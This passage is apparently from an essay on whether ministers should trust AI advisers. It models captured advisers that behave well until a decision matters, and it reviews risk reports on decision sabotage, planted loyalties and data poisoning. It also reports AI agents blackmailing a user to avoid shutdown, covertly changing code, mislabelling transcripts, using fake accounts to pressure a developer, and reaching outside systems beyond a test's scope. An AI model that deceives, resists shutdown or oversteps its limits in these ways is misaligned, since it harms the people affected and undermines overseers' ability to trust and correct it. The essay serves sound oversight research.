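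If the minister delegates only some decisions, she can tolerate much more disagreement. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the chance of rain at 50% and will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Her agent forecasts 60% whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't. She thinks the agent is far too cautious, and that rain is certain when it forecasts 60%. She should still let it decide whether to buy the ticket, because it does better than she would at prices between 0.40 and 0.60 and equally well at other prices. At 0.90, for example, the agent would always turn the ticket down. She would buy it at that price if she had seen a forecast of 60%, but she hasn't seen the forecast, so she would turn it down too.

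Disagreement about values can also be tolerable. In another of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to hold −$400, $25, $100 or $225. The average is −$12.50, so on her own she leaves it shut. Bob gets to rule out one of the wrong amounts before he decides, but he weighs sums of money by their square roots, so that large ones count for less with him than with her. This makes him open the box on some occasions when she would think the risk of losing $400 too great. If he shared her values, his information would earn her about $29 on average. With his own values he still earns her about $23, so she should let him decide. She could even pay him for it, as long as the fee was less than that. (The paper has her pay $50, which on these figures would be too much.)

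Relying on a better-informed adviser can still leave Alice worse off. In a similar example, the box holds −5, 3 or 8, and Alice gains 2 on average by always opening it. Bob's information could raise this to 2.33 if he shared her values. But his values differ from hers by an amount she can't predict, which makes him sometimes too eager to open the box and sometimes too reluctant. Relying on him gains her about 1.92 on average, so she should make this decision herself.

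Reach can matter even when two people have the same information and the same values. Suppose Alice can open three boxes, and opening only the promising ones earns her 0.67 on average. If Bob can open those three and two more, which raise his average to 1.9, she gains by sending him. She should send even an agent who wants to hurt her if his worst option is better for her than her best one. But an agent with a wide reach may also have worse options than she does. An AI system might know manipulation techniques that no human official would think of, or get drawn into fast, high-stakes automated negotiations.

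### Advisers that behave well until it matters

Both models cover one-time decisions. But a minister uses her adviser every week, which seems to give her an advantage because she can see how its advice turns out. Herrmann and colleagues simulated a person learning by trial and error whether to delegate, and the person usually settled on the right answer. They warn, however, that trial and error works less well as the stakes rise. A person can recover from a bad restaurant recommendation and learn from it, but perhaps not from a bad decision to release a dangerous AI model.

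The bigger problem is that a captured adviser may have a reason to behave well at first. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which applies game theory to AI systems that misstate their confidence, draws on economic models from the early 1980s in which someone with bad intentions imitates a reliable partner to build a reputation. Such an adviser has to weigh what it could gain now against what its reputation could gain it later.

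Suppose a minister's captured adviser could gain 1 point by slanting a small decision this year and 30 points by slanting a large one next year. Each attempt has a 50% chance of being caught, in which case the adviser gains nothing and permanently loses its influence. If it waits for the large decision, it can expect to gain 15 points. If it slants the small one first, it can expect half a point from that and 7.5 from the large one, since it has only a 50% chance of keeping its influence until then, for a total of 8. The adviser therefore waits, and the minister gets excellent advice for a year even though the adviser is captured.

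That year should raise her estimates of both *G* and *H*, but it is weak evidence of loyalty, a distinction that the politician in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* misses. If a loyal adviser and a captured one would both have given good advice on every small question, a thousand such answers should leave her 95% confidence in its loyalty unchanged.

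A captured adviser might be less patient than this because it expects a newer model to replace it before the large decision, or it might be bad at hiding its aims. Each small decision it was tempted to slant would then give the minister a real chance of discovering that it was captured.

### When one decision changes the odds on the next

A mistake the doctor makes with one patient doesn't make it harder to notice a mistake with another, but decisions about AI oversight can affect whether anyone can correct later errors.

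Suppose the minister must next decide whether to cut the budget for the staff who check AI advice. They now catch half of the bad advice and would catch a fifth of it after the cut. A captured adviser would argue for the cut. If she thinks it would persuade her, she should use a detection rate of 0.2 in the break-even rule for all her later decisions, even though the staff are still at full strength. The detection rate matters only if the adviser is captured, and in that case it would soon be 0.2. On the earlier figures, relying on the adviser is then worth −0.25 for each later decision. It looked like +0.20 only because she assumed the staff would still catch half of the bad advice.

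She could deal with this fairly simply by setting a fixed multi-year budget without the adviser. Then 0.5 would be the right figure again.

### The right to say no

Asking for advice also differs from handing over a decision, because the minister can reject advice. The break-even rule can account for this by counting a rejection of bad advice as a catch. Fudenberg and Liang's doctor takes the AI's report at face value once it has passed her checks, and Herrmann and colleagues' agent simply acts. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies a decision-maker who has her own information and is advised by an expert who tells the truth with a known probability and might otherwise say anything. She wants the decision rule that does best in the worst case.

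The best rule is for her to set a range of beliefs she will accept from the adviser. She believes any report inside that range, and moves only to the nearest edge if the report falls outside it. A minister whose range is 15% to 60% would accept a report that the new model has a 40% chance of being dangerous, but if the adviser put the chance at 2%, she would act as if it had said 15%. Dworczak and Smolin also show that advice is worth having only if the adviser is likely enough to be honest.

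A simple example shows where such a threshold might lie. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, and will delay its release if the chance is above 10%. A loyal adviser knows the truth and tells her, while a captured one always says that the model is safe. If she is 95% sure that the adviser is loyal and it says "safe", the chance of danger falls to about 2%, and she can allow the release. If she is only 60% sure, the chance falls to about 15%, and she should delay the release whatever the adviser says. The advice can change her decision only if she is more than 74% sure that the adviser is loyal.

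If this adviser warned her that the model was dangerous, she could believe it completely, because a captured adviser would never say so. That holds only if she is right about which way a captured adviser would be biased. An adviser that served the rival company might say that every model except that company's was dangerous.

The right to refuse can lead a minister to delay a harmless model, because she may act on a 15% chance of danger when a loyal adviser has good reason to report 2%. It protects her only if she has some information that didn't come from the adviser. If her 30% estimate came from a briefing the adviser wrote, a captured adviser could have made it 12% from the start.

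### Keeping the stakes low

A captured adviser in these models usually does as much harm as it can on every decision. A real one would probably be helpful most of the time, which strengthens the case for limited use. Suppose an adviser makes 500 recommendations a year, and five of them concern matters that somebody would want to slant. Suppose also that half of the total benefit comes from the other 495, and that even a captured adviser would give good advice on those. If the minister uses it only for the 495, she gains 0.50 whether or not it is loyal. If she uses it for everything, she gains about 0.22 on average, given the earlier figures and assuming half of the bad advice is caught. She does better by leaving it out of the five decisions, even though she is 95% sure it is loyal and those five account for half of the potential benefit.

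This works only if she knows which five decisions they are. The decision on the new model is obviously one, but others are harder to recognize, such as whom to hire as chief scientist or which of two reports to read before a meeting. And if the adviser sorts her papers, it may influence which decisions look minor.

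## Whether present AI systems slant their advice

The minister's 95% confidence in her adviser was invented, and the real figure is unknown. Since 2025, Anthropic has been trying to judge how likely its own models are to slant what governments hear. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not quite negligible. The full pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) lists nine ways this might happen, the last of which is decision sabotage within major governments.

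### Anthropic's assessment of advice to governments

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. In decision sabotage, as the report defines it, a model that can shape much of the information and ideas reaching important decision-makers uses this position to influence government actions in ways that increase its own power to act or serve some other interest of its own. Anthropic believes that governments account for a large majority of the risk that remains after setting aside the use of its models at AI developers.

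The definition covers capture by a model's own aims, but not by its developer.

Anthropic expects that a model slanting its advice would have to choose strategically what to show decision-makers and their staff across many conversations, without being obvious enough to raise concern. It rates the actions this requires as high in frequency and moderate in complexity. It rates those required for a model to copy itself to an outside server as low in frequency and high in complexity, because the model would need to take only a few conspicuous actions, but they would require a lot of skill.

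The main reassurance, which Anthropic rates as strong, is that Opus 4.6 does not seem consistently inclined to slant its advice. In its alignment audit, a set of tests and investigations meant to reveal hidden aims, Anthropic found no coherent aims that would lead the model to sabotage decisions. The evidence for government work comes from "a few very lightweight assessments". Anthropic still considers this evidence largely sufficient to rule out the risk, because a model would have to slant its advice often and in many contexts to influence a government.

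This argument works well for a model that slants its advice indiscriminately. If one answer in a hundred were slanted at random, a test of 300 conversations would have a 95% chance of including at least one slanted answer, although the testers would still have to recognise it. But if the model slanted only its advice on whether to restrict AI developers, and the test included no questions about that, even 300,000 conversations would not reveal the slant. It is also doubtful that influencing a government always takes many attempts. Influencing a law that dozens of people work on probably does, but the minister's decision on Friday might depend on a single summary.

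Anthropic rates governments' caution as a moderate protection. Legislatures and other high-level bodies are slow to adopt new technology, especially when it isn't known to be highly reliable, so a model is unlikely to gain enough influence to matter. Successfully accelerating AI epistemic tools would weaken this protection. A government that cited the February assessment as a reason to adopt AI advisers would remove part of the basis for that assessment.

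Monitoring gets the lowest rating, weak, because Anthropic can see much less of what its models do for outside customers than of what they do inside the company. Anthropic still thinks customers would have a fairly good chance of noticing something wrong, either in the reasoning the model writes out as it works or because its recommendations were clumsy or inexplicable. But a summary that leaves out four test results might not seem clumsy or inexplicable.

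Anthropic's assessment assumes, among other things, that no major government relies on a Claude model so heavily that the model could strongly influence high-stakes decisions. Anthropic says this assumption would be in doubt if there were credible evidence that a major government using Claude relied this heavily on any system built on a language model, even a competitor's. Tests of the models can't show whether such reliance already exists, because it depends on how officials use these systems.

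Other assumptions could fail within a single ministry. Anthropic would want to reassess if a model worked in one of these sensitive settings and fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of its behaviour, which might well be true of an AI that advises a minister confidentially. Anthropic also says that small amounts of extra training can significantly change a model's alignment, so nearly every new version needs at least a partial new audit. The February report includes a brief separate assessment of one such version, Claude Gov, a lightly retrained variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

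### Favouritism and flattery

Anthropic did notice one bias that could affect advice. In automated tests, its models tended to show a more positive view of Anthropic and its leadership than of other leading developers. The company describes this evidence as anecdotal and says the bias doesn't amount to a propensity to sabotage. Even if that is right, a much smaller fault could change a decision. Suppose the minister will delay any model that has more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. Her adviser could put the risk at 9% for its own developer's model and at 11% for an equally risky model from a rival, without either estimate looking odd on its own. She would then release the first model and delay the second.

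Researchers could measure a bias like this by giving an adviser the same safety files under two company names and comparing its recommendations. If it recommended a delay for 60% of the files under a rival's name and 50% under its developer's, researchers would have a good chance of detecting the difference with about 390 files under each name. The files would have to leave out any fair reason to treat the companies differently, such as one company's poor safety record.

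This kind of favouritism can arise unintentionally. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes how a model can pick up unwanted behaviour from unbalanced training data, even if each example looks harmless. For instance, if the data contained more praise of the developer than criticism, the model might learn to prefer that developer. Flattery can arise more simply, when training rewards it directly. Anthropic would expect to see signs of that in the training data or in the tasks it sets during training.

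Anthropic concedes that the effects of unbalanced data are harder to detect, but expects them to be less severe because the model wouldn't pursue them strategically or try to hide them. This argument is more reassuring about the risk of catastrophe than about the minister's decision, since an unplanned bias could change her mind as easily as a planned one.

### Misconduct during tests

The evidence that models will misbehave to complete a task is stronger than the evidence that they pursue aims of their own. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), including researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), studied leading models as autonomous agents in high-stakes simulations. They describe agents that covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. In similar simulations the year before, models blackmailed a user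 to avoid being shut down.

The mislabelling comes closest to slanted advice. A tool like the British civil service's Consult could influence a minister in the same way if it mislabelled the public's replies. But these case studies used artificial scenarios, so they show that models sometimes do such things, not how often an adviser would do them in a ministry.

AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network while it had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 attempts the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts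 to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

This is disturbing for anyone who takes advice from AI, because the model tried to change a person's decision by inventing people who agreed with it. But it was trying to complete its assigned task, by means that nobody had approved. An adviser with the same fault might mislead the inspectors if the minister asked for help getting a model's release past them, but it might not mislead her about whether to release the model.

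A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a LessWrong post, similarly wrote that current AI systems generally don't try to influence the world beyond the task in front of them and don't slip appeals for their favourite causes into unrelated conversations. Another reader suspected that some of the good behaviour the commenter listed reflected an inability to subvert training, and pointed to experiments in which models had behaved strategically during training. The reply was that those experiments had used unrealistic settings that made such behaviour unusually easy.

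In AISI's tests, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the newer models detected that they were being tested. Better training should make an adviser built on one of these models safer, but if the models behaved well only because they detected the test, the results are weak evidence of how they would behave when advising a ministry.

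Anthropic has also had trouble finding misconduct in its own tests. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a batch of records. The company discovered a fourth incident in August, while gathering material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found no other incidents of similar severity.

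That search could look for web addresses and other signs of an internet connection, but slanted advice has no such signs. To detect it, a reviewer would need to know what a fair summary of the same documents looked like. In this case the reviewer was also Claude, which might share whatever bias it was supposed to find.

These events led Anthropic to raise its overall rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" by August. The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It had rated the risk "very low" in February and April, although the April update called it higher than for previous models. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a mistaken "low" in its published description of Mythos 5 to "very low".

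These incidents cast doubt on whether Anthropic would notice if its models misled officials. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the company overlooked the hacking until trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. None of the incidents involved advice to a government, though, so the new rating doesn't mean that Anthropic caught its models misleading officials.

### Unwilling, unable or undetected

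The April update left out the risks of external use, including influence over governments, because so few outside customers had access to Mythos Preview. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers influence over governments again. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from external use unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the August report, attributes this mainly to the assumption that outside organisations use the models less and more conservatively. However, Anthropic thinks harm from external use is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, whereas it considers mitigation likely for most kinds of internal harm.

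The August report breaks the risk from misalignment that nobody planted into three kinds. For each kind, the expected harm is the chance that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do, multiplied by the share of that harm that nobody prevents. As the guide sets them out, Anthropic's ratings are roughly these:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share of harm not prevented |
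|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in a wide range of situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low (the two rated together) | | Low |

An adviser that was honest about roads but slanted about AI would belong in the last row, where Anthropic is less confident than in the row above. Zvi thinks this kind of misalignment may be as dangerous as the pervasive kind, or even worse, because it could arise when the model is sure nobody is testing it or when it has a lot to gain.

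Most of the low ratings depend on Anthropic's further claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If the models can't do that, the fact that nobody has caught them in a serious plot is good evidence that there isn't one. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

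An adviser with a clean record might be unwilling to slant its advice, willing but so bad at it that it would normally be caught, or willing and good enough to avoid notice. Suppose that, before any testing, an adviser is 90% likely to be loyal, and that tests would expose nine in ten disloyal advisers that are bad at hiding their disloyalty but none that are good at it. The table compares a weaker model, which would probably be bad at hiding any disloyalty, with a stronger one that would certainly be good at it.

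| | Weaker model, before tests | Weaker model, after a clean record | Stronger model, before tests | Stronger model, after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 90% | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Disloyal, bad at hiding it | 9% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Disloyal, good at hiding it | 1% | 1% | 10% | 10% |

In the earlier example where the minister's staff caught half of the bad advice, she needed to be 94% sure of her adviser's loyalty. By that standard, the same clean record would be enough for her to rely on the weaker model but not on the stronger one. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why good behaviour becomes less informative as models improve. It can help distinguish a loyal model from a clumsily disloyal one, but not from one whose disloyalty stays hidden.

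Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its April update, which says that a misaligned model might show no noticeable misbehaviour for many months after release because it considered the risk of being caught too great. The company thought this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and weaker models, because it would have expected some earlier failure as a warning. It was less willing to rely on earlier models' good record for Mythos Preview, which was a bigger advance than previous releases.

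Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August report for METR, an outside organization, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their conclusion was similar to Anthropic's: their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to the safeguards or to Anthropic's success in training the models to be loyal. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

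METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review or black out any part of it. The company removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. METR's finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate is still fairly credible, because this arrangement would be more likely to make the review too favorable.

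An adviser's limited capability is a poor reason to trust it for long, because developers are working hard to remove the limits. In a March report on military AI, the American think tank CNAS (2026) expected that as models improve, trust would replace capability as the main constraint on what armed forces can do with AI. The models' capability is also becoming harder to measure. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying that its most concrete tests no longer capture increases in its models' abilities.

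METR's reassurance may also apply less to slanted advice than to other kinds of sabotage. A model might be too unreliable to escape from its developer's computers and keep itself running, but still be able to write a misleading summary. Anthropic rated the complexity of influencing governments as only moderate. The models can evidently summarise documents well, and leaving out the inconvenient ones takes little extra skill. The models might still be unable to do this consistently, for a purpose, without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

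A model's written reasoning is one of the best sources of evidence about what the model is trying to do, but it becomes less informative if developers reward reasoning that looks good. Zvi notes that Anthropic disclosed putting a good deal of this pressure on its models' reasoning. In April Anthropic said it was also somewhat reassured by a limited amount of work examining the activity inside recent models.

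Nearly all of this evidence is about Claude, but ministries also use models from other companies. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The assessment excluded "indirect undermining of human control", according to URIBurner's summary of the results, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. Slanted advice to officials seems to fall under that heading, so a good result for the four companies would not have shown whether their AI advisers were loyal.

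### Loyalties that somebody planted

Models' poor ability to scheme is a weaker reason to dismiss a secret loyalty, because the people who planted it would have done much of the scheming. In February, Anthropic gave its strong rating to the models' apparent lack of bad intentions but made an exception for secret loyalties. It had seen no successful attempt to plant hidden behaviour in its models and thought such an attempt was unlikely to succeed. But it couldn't be confident of catching such behaviour before release, because it knew too little about how governments used Claude and so couldn't test the models in realistic enough conditions.

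Anthropic also checks training data for tampering. In February it was running automatic filters over much, but not all, of the data, and staff were checking samples by hand. It expected to catch most attempts to insert extremely harmful material at the later stages of training, and attempts to insert large amounts of suspicious material at any stage. It didn't think these checks were enough to rule out poisoning. Filters that look for harmful text may also be poorly suited to finding favouritism, which can consist only of praise.

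By August Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the argument is that a capable hidden behaviour would be hard to plant without detection, and that few people would want to plant one because a catastrophe is rarely in anyone's interest. The guide describes this argument as unsatisfying. The point about motives is especially weak for advice, because someone who plants a loyalty in a minister's adviser probably isn't hoping for a catastrophe. A company might want its next model approved, and a foreign state might want to learn the minister's leanings and change them. Either could help cause a catastrophe unintentionally while pursuing its own interests.

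The ministry could make the tests more realistic by giving the adviser files from past ministry decisions. Officials already know what those files contain, so they could see what the adviser leaves out. This might expose a general bias toward one company, but it would be less likely to expose a loyalty that affected only a decision the ministry had never faced, such as whether to delay a model more powerful than any it had considered.

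## How good the advice is on the questions that matter

A loyal adviser is still of little use to the minister if its advice is poor. The case for acceleration assumes that AI tools can help leaders judge dangers better than they do now. People can test this most easily in forecasting.

### Bots against professionals

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which made it unclear what made them experts (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Forecasting contests avoid this problem by scoring predictions and ignoring credentials.

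The forecasting website Metaculus has run contests between people and AI programs, or bots, since 2024. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Ten professional forecasters with excellent records answered a third of the questions, and the bots couldn't see their answers. To choose a bot team, Metaculus ranks the bots on the questions that the professionals didn't answer and takes the top ten, so that a bot can't get into the team through lucky guesses on the shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

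Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines a forecaster's log score as the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. To compare the two teams, Metaculus subtracts the professionals' log score from the bots' and multiplies by 100. Suppose the professionals put the chance of some event at 80% and the bots put it at 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × (ln 0.7 − ln 0.8), or about −13. If it doesn't, they score 100 × (ln 0.3 − ln 0.2), or about +41. If 80% is the right probability, the bots will average about −2.6 points on such questions, even though they score +41 on one in five.

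*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat the bots by 0.26 points per question that summer. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. The last column of the table converts each score into the probability the bots would have given the correct answer on a typical question if the professionals had given it 60%.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 60% |
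|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

Either the professionals or the bots could still be modestly better, because scores in the summer varied so much between questions that the margin of error is about six points either way. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a minister who consulted every system she could find might do worse than one who consulted a few good ones.

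The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and AI systems. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. In September AI systems finished first and second, the first time an AI had won. *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), the Croatian version of The Economist's article on AI forecasters, says the key question is whether prediction has limits that neither people nor AI can pass.

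A third comparison, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, also points to a tie. But some questions on ForecastBench, the institute's own test, come with a prediction market's price, which forecasters can copy. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. When the minister asks about an unreleased model, there will be no market price to copy.

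AI forecasters also do well at beating existing estimates. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) found that the start-up's system predicted company earnings more accurately than Wall Street's estimates 40 times out of 50. Companies report earnings every quarter, though, so a developer of earnings forecasts gets thousands of clear answers a year to learn from.

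### Who would gain from the forecasts

These contests compare AI with people, but the minister would use both. The best forecasters may not gain much from AI help. The professionals in the 2025 contest had AI tools for their research, but those Metaculus asked said learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's methods had helped them more.

Ordinary officials probably have more to gain. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025 language models forecast better than the average member of the public but worse than superforecasters. That comparison doesn't show how much an official would improve by using a model, since she might ignore it when it was right or follow it when it was wrong.

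She can limit that problem by averaging the AI's forecast with her own. Suppose her forecast for an event is 60% and the AI's is 90%, so the average is 75%. If the event happens, the two forecasts score −51 and −11 (log scores multiplied by 100), for a mean of −31, and the averaged forecast scores −29. If it doesn't happen, the mean is −161 and the averaged forecast scores −139. Under this scoring rule, the averaged forecast never scores worse than the mean of the two scores. So if she and the AI are equally good, averaging will on the whole beat relying on either.

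The larger gain may be lower cost. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI forecaster can answer questions that nobody would have paid a team to consider.

It is less clear how much of this gain is due to acceleration. In 2025 Metaculus found that the underlying model mattered more than anything built around it. Its own simple bots, which ran a short prompt on various companies' models, did very well. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of them reached the top ten, so specialised builders had evidently improved on what the models could do alone. But Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind the specialised ones. That fits Forethought's guess that acceleration brings tools forward by weeks or months when they have an obvious market, as forecasting tools now do.

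### Forecasting the effects of a decision

The minister wants to know what will happen if she delays the model and what will happen if she doesn't. Alexander calls these conditional forecasts. He reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The specialists he consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

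Even a perfect conditional forecast could mislead a minister. Suppose half of all new models are risky and half are safe, and ministers delay 80% of the risky ones and 20% of the safe ones. A risky model has a 30% chance of causing a serious incident if released at once and a 20% chance if delayed. For a safe model, the chances are 2% and 1%. Delay therefore lowers the risk for both kinds of model. But most delayed models are risky, so about 16% of delayed models cause an incident, compared with about 8% of those released at once. An adviser that knew only these totals could forecast both figures correctly and still make delay look about twice as dangerous as release.

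The remedy is to ask about risky and safe models separately, and to do the same for anything else that affects both the decision and the outcome. Ten such factors with two possibilities each give 1,024 combinations. No human team would forecast them all, but an AI system could do it fairly cheaply. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but not of any studies of how well it works.

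Such studies are hard to design because nobody can rerun history with a different decision. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. This might show whether AI systems confuse a cause with a coincidence, although a ministry's decisions are much messier than those in a game.

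AI may be especially hard to forecast. Alexander writes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated its progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year. By November AI had solved one. A single miss like this is only weak evidence of bad forecasting, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. Some specialists still doubt that AI is harder to forecast than other subjects.

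One possible explanation is that forecasters favour the status quo, a habit that serves them well on other subjects. Metaculus prompts its simple bots to do this because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is usually sound advice, and in the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the bot contest resolved to "no". But the minister needs her adviser most when things are changing quickly, and a forecaster with this habit could make an honest error that leaves her unprepared. Finnveden hoped that good tools would correct leaders who underestimate the danger from AI, but the best forecasters have so far tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress too.

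### When answers come late or never

A minister also needs advice that goes beyond forecasts, such as what her government should aim for in negotiations with China, or what evidence should count as proof that a model is safe. Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought explains why AI might improve more slowly at this work than at building technology. An engineer usually finds out quickly whether something works, and can often use a precise mathematical model or split the job into specialised parts. A policy analyst has to combine scraps of evidence from many subjects and correct for political bias, and may never learn whether the advice was right. Finnveden observes that it is easier to tell whether a company has built a powerful technology than whether someone correctly forecast that its release would be catastrophic.

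One reader raised an objection of this kind to Forethought's *AI for epistemics*, complaining that AI was advancing quickly in mathematics and programming while doing little for philosophy or long-term strategy. A commenter on *Good AI epistemics as an offramp*, whom the reply calls "Wei" (presumably Wei Dai), argues that AI becomes superhuman where developers can supply plenty of data or feedback, and that both are scarce in philosophy and strategy. Good AI advice on those subjects might therefore require systems that learn from as few examples as people do. But such systems would probably be far more capable at everything else too, and they might arrive before anyone knew how to control them. If so, speeding up the advice the minister most needs would also bring forward the danger she needs advice about.

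The alternative is to find a method that helps most with subjects where data is scarce. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence must lag behind its technical abilities. Finnveden, in a 2024 essay, is hopeful about research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. For instance, an AI might break an argument into small steps so that people could check a sample of them. This should help most where feedback is poor, since engineers already have better ways to find their mistakes. Developers could also train models on comments from policy analysts and strategists, though a model can hardly learn from them what they don't know themselves.

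In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly.

For example, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Neither succeeded. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

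Slow feedback can't fully explain this failure, because the models could run an experiment and measure the result. They may have been bad at judging which ideas were worth trying, a skill a strategist also needs. Their write-ups also overstated what they had achieved, which Epoch could tell because it knew how large the gains were. If an adviser's paper on negotiating with China overstated its case, the minister would have no such measurement to check it against.

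### Whether general reasoning will close the gap

One reply is that general improvements in AI reasoning will extend to these subjects too, and the forecasting results give this some support. Metaculus has kept the prompt for its simple bots much the same since 2024, so their results mostly reflect the models inside them. A bot running GPT-4o came fourth in the contest for the third quarter of 2024 but 82nd out of 96 in the contest for the second quarter of 2025, as competitors adopted newer models. A similar bot running o3, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI, came second in the later contest. The questions covered subjects such as geopolitics and elections, so better general models were producing better judgements outside mathematics and programming.

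De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later de Neufville thought the models were close, partly because AI systems had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. That made it harder to believe that they couldn't produce insights of their own.

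This evidence answers part of the objection. Strategy is difficult partly because its subject matter is messy, and the forecasting contests suggest that AI can now handle a good deal of mess. But strategy is also difficult because results come late, and every question in those contests had an answer within months. A system could become excellent at predicting next quarter's politics by learning how slowly most things change, and still be unable to give useful advice about an unprecedented event. The evidence therefore makes it likely that strategic advice will improve, but the minister can learn little from it about how good that advice is now, or how to tell when it has become good enough.

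### What weak advice does to the bet

If AI advice on strategy is still mediocre, accelerating these tools would help the minister less than the forecasting scores suggest. A captured adviser would also do less harm, provided that she knows the advice is mediocre and gives it little weight.

The break-even rule shows how much depends on that condition. In the earlier example, where the minister's staff caught half of the bad advice, relying on the adviser was worth +0.20. If the adviser is just as loyal but its advice is only half as useful, and she trusts it as much as before, the gain halves while the harm stays the same, and the value drops to −0.28. Following the advice half as often would halve her expected loss to 0.14, but she would do better not to rely on it at all.

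A captured adviser can also do harm without being a good strategist. It can leave four test results out of a summary without knowing how to negotiate with China. Finnveden notes that it is easier to measure whether an AI system has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. If developers train on what they can measure, strategic advice may become convincing before it becomes good. The harm a captured adviser could do would then grow faster than the benefit of a loyal one.

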